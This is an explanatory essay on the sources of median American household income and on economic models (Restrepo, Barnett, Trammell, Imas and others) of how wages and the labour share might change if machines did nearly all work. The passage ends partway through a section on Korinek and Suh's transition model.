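# Median American income after near-complete automation of labour, and the bargaining-power argument

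## Where a median American's income comes from

If machines did more than 97 percent of the work in the United States, how much income would a typical American have? And could people whose labour nobody needed still secure a share of what the machines produced?

Most working-age Americans live on pay, either their own or that of someone they live with. Before considering the loss of that pay, it helps to know how much of a typical income it makes up and what the rest consists of. The government publishes good statistics on this, but several different measures are called "income", and they can differ by tens of thousands of dollars.

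### What the median measures

Half of American households have more income than the median household, and half have less. The median household's income was $87,460 in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). The average, which is total income divided by the number of households, is higher because a small number of very large incomes pull it up. If the richest family in a town doubles its income, the town's average rises but its median stays the same. People often confuse the two. For example, WYSO's *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025* (2026), a public-radio news story, gives the same $87,460 as the income of the "average family".

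The median personal income in the United States was about two thirds of the average in 2024. The median for people aged 15 and over was $45,140, according to FRED's *Median Personal Income in the United States*, a Census series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. That is roughly $46,000 at 2025 prices. The average was $68,720 in 2024 and $70,390 in 2025, both at 2025 prices, according to FRED's *Real Mean Personal Income in the United States*.

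Household income is larger than personal income because it combines what everyone at one address receives. Two people who each receive $45,000 make a $90,000 household. Either measure can be appropriate, but a claim about "the median American" can be off by a factor of two if it switches between them.

Real income is income adjusted for inflation, so it measures what a household can buy. The median household income for 2019 was $83,260 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Median Income of Asian and Hispanic Households Rose From 2023 to 2024* (2025) and $85,320 in CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025*, because the first figure is in 2024 dollars and the second is in 2025 dollars. Measured in constant dollars, the median household gained only about 2.5 percent in the six years to 2025, after gaining 19 percent in the six years before that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median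 weekly earnings increased over the year* (2026) put median pay for full-time workers at $1,251 a week in the second quarter of 2026. That was up 4.6 percent in a year, but consumer prices rose 3.9 percent, which offset most of the raise.

Adjusting income for prices could matter far more after near-complete automation than it does now. A household with half as many dollars would be twice as well off if everything it bought cost a quarter as much, but much worse off if prices fell only for things it didn't buy.

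(A warning about vocabulary: the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* uses "money income" as a technical term for income before tax that leaves out benefits in kind, such as health insurance. It does not mean income unadjusted for inflation.)

The median is a position in the income ranking, and different households can occupy it at different times. Even in ordinary years, households move up and down so much that, as the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income in 2020* points out, those in any income group are not the same as those a year earlier. Near-complete automation would change the ranking far more. Two salaried lawyers with a mortgage and few savings might drop from near the top to well below the middle, while a retired couple with a pension and some shares might move up past them without gaining a dollar. The new median household could easily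 be that retired couple. So if the median fell from, say, $87,000 to $60,000, the household now in the middle need not have lost $27,000, and might have lost nearly all its previous income or none of it.

### Wages, assets, transfers and taxes

Whoever is in the middle, the income of that household has four parts:

**median income = wages + income from assets + transfers − taxes**

Wages here means everything people receive for working, including the health premiums their employers pay. Income from assets includes interest, dividends, rent, gains from selling assets, and pensions built up from savings. Transfers are government payments and benefits, such as Social Security and food assistance. Income from a business whose owner also works in it is partly wages and partly income from assets, and there is no clean way to split it.

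The identity holds for each household, including the one in the middle, but not for medians taken separately. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. household income reaches a record high, but gains were uneven* reports a Census median after taxes and tax credits of $76,060 for 2025. The $11,400 difference between that and the pre-tax median of $87,460 is not necessarily any household's tax bill, because the household in the middle before tax may not be in the middle after it.

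The best source for the size of each part is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency that analyses taxes and spending for Congress, because it combines tax returns with survey data. It reports averages for each fifth of households, and the middle fifth is a fair stand-in for the median household. The figures below are for 2021, as presented in *Federal Fiscal System Is Very Progressive* (Hodge, 2024). Market income is everything households receive from private sources.

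| Average per household, 2021 | Lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market income | $15,400 | $70,400 | $403,400 |
| Government benefits | $28,200 | $22,600 | $17,000 |
| Federal taxes | −$5,200 | $6,700 | $103,600 |
| Income after benefits and taxes | $48,700 | $86,300 | $316,800 |

(The negative tax in the lowest fifth is a net payment from the government, through tax credits that exceed the tax owed.)

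About three quarters of the middle fifth's income before tax came from the market, and the rest came from transfers. Two things inflate the transfer share. Pandemic relief raised incomes that year by about $5,500 per household, partly through benefits and partly through lower taxes. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) also counts Medicare, Medicaid and employers' health insurance premiums as income, which the Census Bureau's usual measure does not. Such insurance averaged $15,300 across all households in 2021, or 12.3 percent of income after taxes and transfers, up from 6.1 percent in 1979, according to CBO's *Sensitivity of the Distribution of Household Income* (2026). Households can't spend this insurance on rent or other expenses, though it is worth a great deal to anyone who falls ill.

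Labour income makes up most of the average household's income in every income fifth, including the highest (Congressional Budget Office, *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022*, 2026). In *Capital Income as a Share of Compensation*, Blasi and Kruse (2022) used the CBO's 2018 figures to calculate that the middle fifth received 2.7 percent of all capital income. Capital income averaged $13,400 per household overall, so this share comes to roughly $1,800 per household in the middle fifth, or about 2 percent of the group's income. Dividends accounted for about $500 of that amount and realised capital gains for about $400. Blasi and Kruse also found that business income played no meaningful role for the bottom four fifths.

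The $1,800 figure is somewhat lower than what these households get from owning assets. CBO counts retirement income separately, and many middle-income families own stock only through a pension fund. The figure also excludes gains on unsold shares. Even after a generous correction, though, wages are many times larger than income from assets.

### Marginal product and the labour share

The standard explanation of wage levels starts from the marginal product, which is the extra output from adding one more worker or machine.

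Suppose a bakery with ten workers makes $3,000 a day after paying for flour and energy, and would make $3,150 with eleven. The eleventh worker's marginal product is $150 a day, so the owner has no reason to pay an eleventh worker more than that. If she pays much less, a rival can profit by hiring the same person for a little more. Where employers compete, pay settles near $150, and if the workers are interchangeable, it settles there for all eleven. The average of $286 that the bakery makes per worker does not affect their pay.

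The labour share of a business's or a country's income is the part that goes to people for working. In the bakery it is eleven times $150, or $1,650 out of $3,150, a little over half. The rest is the capital share, which goes to whoever owns the ovens and the building.

A new machine can therefore raise or lower wages. A better oven may let an extra worker turn out more bread, which raises that worker's marginal product. But if a machine can do that worker's job for $40 a day, the owner will not pay a person more than about $40 to do it, however much bread the bakery sells.

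In official figures for American businesses outside farming, the labour share was a little over 60 percent in 1987 and stayed near that level until about 2000. It then fell, and since 2010 it has mostly been in the middle or upper fifties. Real median household income still rose about 30 percent between 1987 and 2024, from $64,650 to $83,730 in 2024 dollars, according to FRED's *Real Median Household Income in the United States*. Workers as a group got a smaller share of a much larger total, and their income can grow as long as the total grows faster than their share shrinks.

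The labour share on its own is also a poor guide to median income, because it combines the pay of chief executives and cleaners. If executives' pay rises and cleaners' pay falls by the same total, the labour share does not change.

The capital share is much larger than the capital income recorded in household statistics, which Blasi and Kruse put at about 8 percent of gross national income in 2018. Part of the difference is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, part is the rental value of owner-occupied homes, and part is profit that companies keep and reinvest. Reinvested profit makes shareholders wealthier but does not appear as anyone's income until they sell. If nearly all national income went to capital, much of it might not reach any household, even a rich one, as income in a given year.

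### If wages collapsed

At present, growth in national output reaches the median household mainly through the labour market. When firms produce more, they bid for more workers or more productive ones. This link is loose. Watson and Kraschel's *After Pandemic Relief Ended, CBO Shows Federal Taxes Remained Progressive in 2022* reports from CBO data that between 1979 and 2022, income after taxes and transfers grew by about 65 percent for the middle three fifths of households and by 144 percent for the highest fifth. The middle group's gain was still substantial, and most of the income behind it was pay.

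Without pay, a household in the middle fifth would have had about $25,000 in 2021, much of it health insurance. This rough estimate combines $22,600 in benefits with about $2,000 in income from assets, and assumes almost no federal tax. Some households would also keep income from a pension or a business, and many would qualify for aid they do not get now. Households in the lowest fifth, which had little market income, received $33,400 in benefits and tax credits that year. However, Social Security and much of Medicare rely on payroll taxes, so a collapse in wages would cut into the funding for transfers just as most people came to depend on them.

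This doesn't determine where the median income would end up, because the output would still exist and somebody would receive it. To illustrate how wide the range is, consider a hypothetical economy with output of 100 per household, of which 60 goes to labour and 40 to capital, ignoring taxes and transfers for now. The median household receives three quarters of the average wage income (45) and one eighth of the average capital income (5), for a total of 50. The one-eighth figure is close to the actual ratio for the middle fifth in 2018.

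If machines double output to 200 and the labour share drops to 5 percent, wages average 10 per household, and the median household earns 7.5. Capital income averages 190 per household, and the median household gets an eighth of that, about 24. Its total income is then roughly 31, nearly two fifths less than before, even though output has doubled.

Several things could reverse that loss. The median household's income would return to 50 without redistribution if output rose to 320 instead of 200, or if the household's capital income were 22 percent of the average instead of 12.5 percent. The government could also tax capital income and divide the proceeds equally among all households. A tax of about 11 percent would restore the median to 50, and a tax of 30 percent would raise it to about 81. These figures assume that the tax neither discourages investment nor drives it abroad. They also assume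 that the people who own the machines cannot block the tax, which would depend on how much power everyone else still had.

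## What it means for 97 percent of work to be automated

In the hypothetical economy whose output doubled, the fall in wages to 5 percent of income was an assumption. If machines did 97 percent of the work, wages' share of income might not fall that far, or it might fall further, depending on what the 97 percent counts and how much buyers would pay people for the remaining work.

### Four ways to count

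The simplest way to measure 97 percent automation is to count tasks. O*NET, the government's catalogue of occupations, divides American jobs into roughly 19,000 tasks, such as reconciling accounts or taking a patient's blood pressure. If machines did 97 percent of them, people would still do about 570. But this count gives a rare task the same weight as one that fills the day, so those 570 might take up 1 percent or 40 percent of today's working time. Alex Imas, an economist who works on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that O*NET is rarely updated and of very low quality.

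Measuring automation by hours worked solves the weighting problem. If people's paid hours fell by 97 percent, the average 40-hour week would shrink to 72 minutes, or three workers in a hundred would keep full-time jobs and the rest would have none. Most people probably imagine something like this when they hear that machines will do nearly everything. Automating 97 percent of tasks wouldn't necessarily cut hours by that much, because workers could spend the freed hours on the remaining tasks or on new ones.

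A third option is to measure spending. Of everything buyers pay to get work done, 97 percent would go to the owners of machines and 3 percent to people. This reading is closest to the labour share, so it matters most for the median income. People's share of spending can be higher or lower than the share of today's hours they still work. They could work 3 percent of today's hours and earn half of all spending on work if buyers needed them badly enough, or they could keep working full-time for 3 percent of it.

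A list of today's tasks leaves out work that nobody has thought of yet. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can functionally replace human workers in every task, including any task people might create in future. Automating 97 percent of work in that sense is a far stronger condition than automating 97 percent of today's tasks, because machines would also do nearly all the new jobs.

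### What machines can do and what firms let them do

On any of these counts, machines could do more work than firms have handed over to them. Imas told Patel that telephone companies had the technology in 1920 to replace their operators but took about 20 years to do it. The operators mostly found other work, at lower pay.

Unreliability causes some of the delay. A machine that does nine tenths of a lawyer's job slightly worse than the lawyer may not be worth using even for that part, if one mistake can ruin the client. Licensing rules and the wish to have somebody to blame also keep people in jobs. Imas expects such rules to protect some human work whether or not the human adds anything. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch who took part in the same interview, thinks the rules will weaken once institutions run by AI clearly outperform the others.

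The reliability problem could later put human workers at a disadvantage. If firms reorganise production around machines that work thousands of times faster than humans, using a person for one step would slow down all the others. A firm might then refuse to hire someone who could do that step well.

So a forecast that AI will be able to do 97 percent of tasks by some year is weak evidence about the median income in that year. Most people might still be working, perhaps for less than they earned before.

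### What happened to farm work

Farming was once most of the work that Americans did. Weiss (1992), in *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860*, estimates that 74.4 percent of the labour force worked on farms in 1800, counting enslaved people and children from the age of ten, and 55.8 percent in 1860. The share was 38.8 percent in 1900 and 1.7 percent in 1990, according to USDA (2012), the Department of Agriculture. By 2022 it was 1.2 percent, as Kassel (2023), in *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*, reports. (Estimates for the early years vary. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, which draws optimistic conclusions from this history, uses 81 percent for 1810, where Weiss has 72.3.)

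The number of farm workers didn't fall, though. Weiss counts 1.27 million in 1800, and Kassel counts 2.6 million farm jobs in 2022, some of them part-time. But the population grew from 5.3 million to about 333 million over that period. Ignoring trade, each farm worker fed about four people in 1800 and nearly 130 in 2022. The farm labour used to feed each American therefore fell by about 97 percent.

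That slightly overstates the saving, because some of the work moved to people who make tractors, seed and fertiliser. The USDA Economic Research Service counts about 1.56 million jobs in farm supply. Including them brings the reduction to 95 percent.

Farming shows what can happen when machines take over nearly all the work in a sector that employs three quarters of the workforce. People moved into factories, and later into offices, shops and hospitals, and average wages rose enormously. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, reports that capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. Someone in 1800 who correctly predicted that machines would do most of the tasks people did then would have been badly wrong to infer that hours or wages would collapse.

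Food became cheap, and people can only eat so much, so they spent more of their money on things that still needed people. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, cites estimates by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that this income effect accounts for over 75 percent of the shift between sectors. Changes in relative prices explain the rest, through what economists call the Baumol effect. When machines make some goods cheaper, services that need as much labour as before, such as haircuts and nursing, become more expensive by comparison. A nurse could earn more in an industry with better machines, so hospitals have to raise pay to keep her. If patients keep coming despite higher prices, nursing takes a growing share of spending.

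Both mechanisms require other jobs that displaced workers can move into. A farm hand who lost his job to a reaper could learn to run a loom or keep accounts, because no machine could yet do those things alone. Barnett objects to the farming precedent because AGI could do the new job too. In that case people would be in the position of horses, which did not move into other work when engines replaced them.

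*What about the horses*, a reply to Barnett, gives three reasons why people might fare better than horses did: engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a perfect substitute for people; people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital; and people own the AIs and will spend some of the gains on one another's services. The first reason amounts to denying that full automation will happen, so it doesn't show that people would fare better if it did, and the third depends on which people own the AIs.

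We can't settle this from history, because no industry has yet removed people from every stage of production. Trammell points out that even for computers and electronics, if you count the whole supply chain, including the parts and the machines that made them, only about half of the value goes to capital and the rest goes to workers.

### The last 3 percent

Suppose machines do 97 percent of the work behind everything the economy produces, and people must still do the other 3 percent. Each unit of output would still need a few minutes of human time. If the whole workforce moved into those remaining tasks, it could support about 33 times today's output (1/0.03). Everyone could still be working full-time at that level.

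The remaining 3 percent of tasks could keep everyone employed only if people can all learn them and output grows 33-fold. If output grew only tenfold, the economy would need 30 percent of today's human hours. Growing 33-fold would take about 177 years at 2 percent a year, or about 13 years at 30 percent. If automation happened much faster than growth, many people could be out of work for a long time even though the economy could eventually employ them all. Buyers would also have to want the extra output, and Americans did not eat 30 times as much food when it became cheap.

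Fixed proportions are an extreme case, since buyers can usually economise on whatever becomes expensive. To allow for this, let p be the cost of human tasks relative to machine tasks, and let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one with the other as p changes. Human tasks have a weight of 0.03, meaning that they would take 3 percent of spending if both kinds cost the same. Then:

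**human share of spending = 0.03p^(1−s) / (0.03p^(1−s) + 0.97)**

The exponent comes from two opposing effects. When human tasks become p times as expensive relative to machine tasks, buyers purchase relatively fewer of them, by a factor of p^s. If s = 0.5 and p = 100, the relative price rises a hundredfold and the relative quantity falls tenfold, so the ratio of spending on human tasks to spending on machine tasks rises tenfold, from 3:97 to 30:97. People then receive 24 percent of the total.

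| Elasticity of substitution (s) | p = 1 | p = 100 | p = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 3% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 24% | 76% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

The 3 percent of tasks left to people can account for nearly all spending or almost none, depending on s, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks. Cheaper machines raise the human share of spending if s is below 1, the condition for a strong Baumol effect, and reduce it if s is above 1. At s = 0.5, the human share would return to 60 percent, about the traditional labour share, when human tasks cost roughly 2,350 times as much as machine tasks.

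Most estimates of s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. But those studies measured machines that couldn't do most human jobs, and Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise once machines can. The economist Brian Albrecht also finds that plausible, but in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) he stresses that an elasticity above 1 can still be far from infinite. Labour becomes worthless only if the elasticity is infinite, when employers would replace all their workers with robots that were 1 percent cheaper. Short of that, Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could rise to 60 or 70 percent and then stop, if returns on new machines eventually fell too low for people to keep investing.

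Computing is a good test because few things have become so cheap so fast. The world has perhaps a trillion times more transistors than it once had, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to work by the economist Chad Jones that Patel described. The supply of transistors grew faster than people found valuable uses for them. This pattern may have changed recently. Patel noted that an H100, a chip used for AI, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. Better AI models had made the old chips useful for more valuable work.

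Shifts in demand have also pushed the labour share both up and down. *Latent changes in the labour share* (Goos and van't Klooster, 2026) finds that large shifts in American spending between sectors have so far had offsetting effects, and concludes that technological progress need not reduce the labour share forever.

Another problem with the high shares in the table is that they require p to stay high. Human tasks can cost 10,000 times as much as machine tasks only if no machine can do them for less. The more expensive the last human tasks become, the more an inventor can earn by automating them. The people doing them might hold out for very good pay in the meantime, but in Pascual Restrepo's model of wages, for instance, machines eventually take over all such bottleneck work.

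### Work that people want a person to do

Some tasks might not be automated because the buyer wants a human to do them. A robot that plays the cello perfectly is no substitute for a cellist if the audience came to hear a person. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement, and expects it to grow as machines make everything else cheap.

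One of Imas's examples is Starbucks. The technology to make coffee with very few staff has existed for years, and the company had been automating more of its work. It then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Imas also thinks personal contact is at the core of many existing jobs. A doctor now spends much of the day on paperwork and phone calls. Machines could do all of that, but patients might still pay more to have a person explain the diagnosis.

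Some experimental evidence supports the preference. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, varying the number of copies and whether AI had been involved. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. Spending surveys also support the preference. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the multiple is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in the broad sectors where human contact matters, and argues that labour will keep a substantial share of the economy, though perhaps a smaller one than now.

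The 50 million figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these people work in education, care and hospitality, where customers have had little chance to choose a machine that does the job equally well. Some parents surely want a human teacher, but others may just want their children to learn to read. Imas acknowledges that nobody has collected the data that would separate these motives, namely what people would pay for otherwise identical services with and without a human.

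Trammell has done more than most critics to show how the idea could work. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell imagines people who get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and human services, L, according to

**u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)**

Human services can give these people at most one unit of satisfaction, while machine-made goods can give them up to ten. But the number of humans is limited, and machines can multiply. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit of each adds to satisfaction, the human share of spending is 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. Once people have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, doubling the amount again adds almost nothing to their satisfaction, so they would rather buy a human service, such as a concert.

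Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run, mainly because the ceiling of ten would not stay fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero. Many people are attached to Coca-Cola's original drink, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now because other companies kept inventing new drinks. Advanced AI would presumably invent new products much faster than people have.

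Human services would also have to compete for people's time. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, many people would choose it over a play even if the play were free. Human services would face competition from other things that stay scarce, too, such as beaches and minerals. Mining currently makes up 1.2 percent of the American economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent.

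Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison because care, teaching and hospitality are much larger sectors. He adds that craftsmen lost out to factories when most households still needed cheaper goods, and that richer households might go back to paying for work done by people. That is possible, but Trammell's point about new products also applies to nurses and teachers if people come to prefer what machines offer instead.

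Patel objects that only humans want a human barista. If machines build factories, do research and make more machines, most of the economy's purchases might never involve anyone with that preference. Rich people spend heavily on personal services, but Patel notes that they keep most of their wealth invested, and in a fully automated economy that investment would buy machines made by other machines. A few owners who always preferred to reinvest could eventually account for most of the economy.

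Barnett's argument is mainly about machines that match workers' abilities, so it leaves open whether buyers would pay extra for a human. But Barnett also points out that the existence of jobs guarantees very little, since anyone can find work at a low enough wage. This applies to the relational sector too. If tens of millions of former drivers, clerks and programmers tried to become carers and baristas, they would compete with existing workers, and pay could fall even while total spending on human services rose.

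As with the pay of executives and cleaners, the division of income within the sector also matters, because high earnings for a few stars would do almost nothing for the median. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could keep labour's share of income noticeable while everyone else's wages dwindled as a share of the total.

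## What human labour would earn

Economists who have modelled full automation mostly agree that labour's share of income would fall, but they disagree about wages. In some models wages end up higher than before automation, and in others they are too low to buy food.

### Paid what the machine would cost

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from two assumptions. Given enough compute, machines can do every kind of work, which is how Restrepo defines AGI. And the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. (Compute here includes the energy and equipment that physical jobs require.) For each kind of work:

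**work completed = human labour + compute / α**

where α is the compute it takes to do what one person does in a day. If α is 5 for planning deliveries, five units of compute replace one planner for a day.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. Likely examples are producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at its current level without limiting growth. Restrepo suggests that it includes crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

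Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. For example, if only people repaired power lines while growing compute expanded the rest of the economy, the price of a repair would rise until it exceeded the cost of the compute needed to do it. Supplementary work may never become that expensive, and some of it could stay with people permanently.

Before this point, compute and labour multiply each other's value, because extra compute is of little use without people to do the rest. Afterwards they simply add up. A worker whose job would take five units of compute frees those five units for use elsewhere, so hiring the worker is equivalent to having five more units. Leaving aside supplementary work that only people do:

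**output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)**

Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which workers earn exactly their marginal product. A worker's wage is therefore the amount of compute that would replace that worker, multiplied by A, the output from one unit of compute. People who do supplementary work earn less than this, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work.

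This also answers the common worry that no one would hire a person if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The robot would be cheap only at today's electricity prices. Trammell points out in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that a kilowatt-hour could produce a lot of valuable goods once such robots existed, so power companies could charge a lot for it.

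In a small example, an economy of 100 workers makes only boats. A boat requires nine days of routine work and one day of skilled work, and any worker can do either kind. A machine uses 1 unit of compute to do a day of routine work and 3 units to do a day of skilled work, so building a boat entirely by machine takes 12 units.

| Stage | Compute per day | Boats per day | Daily wage, in boats | Labour share |
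|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Machines can do routine work | 11,700 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Machines can do all work | 11,700 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Compute grows about tenfold | 119,700 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25% |

In the second row, skilled workers are the bottleneck. Most of the compute is idle and earns nothing, so the workers receive the whole output. Once machines can do the skilled work, each worker saves only 3 units of compute, enough to make a quarter of a boat. That wage is still two and a half times the original. Further growth in compute doesn't change the wage, which becomes an ever smaller share of total output.

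The actual economy is far from the last row. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers can perform about 10^21 at most, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If machines needed as much computation as brains do, compute would have to grow by a factor of roughly 100,000 to 10 million to match eight billion people. But Restrepo also cites an estimate of 10^54 operations a second for the distant future, which would make labour's share too small to measure.

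### Higher than before, but before what?

Restrepo argues that full automation cannot reduce total wages. If some workers set up a zone without AI, they could produce as much as they did before AGI. If that were more than they now earn, moving them into the zone would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their current wages must be at least as high as the old ones. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) describes a related earlier theorem, in which new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods.

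The "before" in Restrepo's theorem is an economy with no compute, which is the first row of the boat table. The United States today is somewhere between the first row and the second. Between the second row and the third, output rises tenfold and wages fall by three quarters. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion* that gains from no automation to full automation don't imply gains from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite work by Autor and Thompson showing that wages fell when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

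Restrepo's own account of the transition supports them in part. If the quality of AI limits automation, a group of workers sees its wages drop suddenly when machines can do the last task that only that group could do. If a shortage of compute limits it, each group's pay changes gradually, and total wages rise throughout.

The theorem is also about total wages, and the median worker's wage could fall while the total rises. A worker's pay depends on how much compute it takes to replace that worker. If replacing a plumber took 50 times as much compute as replacing an accountant, the plumber would earn 50 times as much. Trammell likewise shows that full automation could lower almost everyone's wages if people have different skills and can't switch between them.

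Restrepo's second model, in which AI also does scientific research, is more hopeful because its equations imply that wages rise in step with technology. Technology keeps raising the output from each unit of compute, and a worker is still worth a fixed amount of compute. Even so, labour's share of income goes to zero because the amount of compute also grows.

### When land runs short

A real zone without AI would need farmland, energy and metals as well as people. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for these resources. Barnett thinks it would have to, and that wages could therefore fall below what a person needs to survive.

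Barnett uses a standard production function:

**Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1**

Y is output, A is the level of technology (not Restrepo's A), L is labour, K is capital and W is land. Each input's exponent is its share of income. AGI counts as labour because it can do anything a worker can, so deploying it is like adding a huge number of workers.

Capital might be scarce at first, because AGIs could multiply as fast as firms can make the hardware, while doubling the railway network would take much longer. If the exponent on labour, a, is 0.6 and labour grows tenfold while everything else stays fixed, wages fall by 60 percent. Barnett doesn't put much weight on this result alone, because AGIs could also build infrastructure and do research.

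Land is a more lasting constraint. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of m and land doesn't, wages change by a factor of m^(−c), where c is the share of income that goes to land and other fixed resources. If that share is a tenth, a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital cuts wages in half.

Better technology pushes wages up. With c at 0.1 and the machine workforce and its capital growing 30 percent a year, technology would have to improve by about 2.7 percent a year to keep wages level. Barnett thinks AI research could achieve this for many years, and wages might even rise. But technology can't keep improving at a steady rate forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, scarcity pushes wages down.

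In farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pushed wages down to subsistence. Wages could not stay below that level, because people starved and the workforce shrank. A workforce of AGIs could keep growing until wages fell to the cost of running one more AGI, which might be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years (by 2045) and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers. They are personal judgements and are not derived from the production function.

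The 100-year guess fits the land argument better than the 20-year one. With 30 percent annual growth, c at 0.1 and no technological progress, wages would fall by about 40 percent in 20 years and by 90 percent in 88 years. A crash below subsistence by 2045 would require a severe shortage of capital or a much larger role for land. Land's role could be larger than the formula implies, because the formula holds land's share of income constant. If machines were a poor substitute for land, that share would grow as land became scarcer, and wages would fall faster. Trammell notes that natural resources currently receive a small share of output, and treats them as a minor force unless the economy moves far from where it is now.

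### What separates the two results

In Restrepo's model, workers can always produce what they used to because they need only their own labour, whereas in Barnett's they also need land, which they have to pay for. If an acre of solar panels powered machines that earned $1 million a year, a farmer would have to pay about that much to rent the acre. The farmer would have nothing left after paying the rent, even with the same skills and crops as before.

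The difference is whether compute and labour have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both doubles output. They do in Restrepo's model. If land is fixed, doubling both less than doubles output, and each additional worker or machine leaves less land for the others. Restrepo responds that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the total of wages and land rents would still rise, but that would help only people who own land or get a share of the rent in some other way.

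Constant returns don't fully protect workers either. Trammell gives an example in which investors can use capital to equip people or to build factories that run without them. As the factories improve, capital moves into them, leaving workers with less equipment. If a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to the owners of equipment, a fourfold improvement in the factories cuts wages in half. Wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves fast enough to compensate.

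Wages can fall whenever workers need an input that the owners of machines will pay more for, so Barnett's result doesn't depend on that input being land. The problem is hardest to fix when it is land, because nobody can make much more of it.

### Comparative advantage and promotion to management

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would.

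Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in a day, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The robot is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking. If robots do both jobs, a meal will sell for as much as ten reports, so the person can cook a meal and trade it for ten reports instead of spending the day writing one.

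The gain from trade is large, but the person still earns only one meal a day. If food, rent and clothing cost the equivalent of three meals, that isn't a living wage. Barnett therefore says comparative advantage is compatible with wages at any level, including below subsistence. The principle guarantees only that people do at least as well by trading as they would on their own with the same land and tools, which they may no longer be able to afford.

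Restrepo also argues that AI would not necessarily do some jobs and leave the rest to people. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, the larger one ends up producing both goods, and its costs set their relative prices. The person's meal above therefore sells for what it would cost a robot to make, no matter how many people would like to charge more.

Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, published a reply that accepts Barnett's point about comparative advantage but rejects most of the rest of his argument. It objects to treating AI as labour, since people buy and own it like any other machine, and more capital has been raising wages throughout the industrial era. The reply predicts that AI will take over different jobs at different speeds and that people will be promoted in the meantime, with programmers leading teams of AI programmers and writers editing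 AI journalists. It also predicts that far more people will start companies, because AI employees will be cheap and won't need recruiting or motivating, and suggests that people might study longer, retire earlier and take more holidays.

Wages depend on whether AI can do everything a worker can. Calling it labour or capital makes little difference, and wages also collapse in models that count it as capital. The promotion argument is more persuasive, but it holds only until AI can manage other AI. According to the reply, people would then live mainly from what they own, and it is absurd to worry about wages in a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology.

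This is closer to Barnett's view than the tone of the reply suggests. Barnett forecasts a collapse in wages but expects people to live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025) again predicted that wages would collapse and that most people would probably become vastly better off. The two sides do disagree about how long well-paid work will last, and about whether wages below subsistence would matter if everyone had another income.

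### Automation against investment

Korinek and Suh modelled the transition before Restrepo did, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages can collapse before automation is complete. They rank tasks by the compute each requires. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker.

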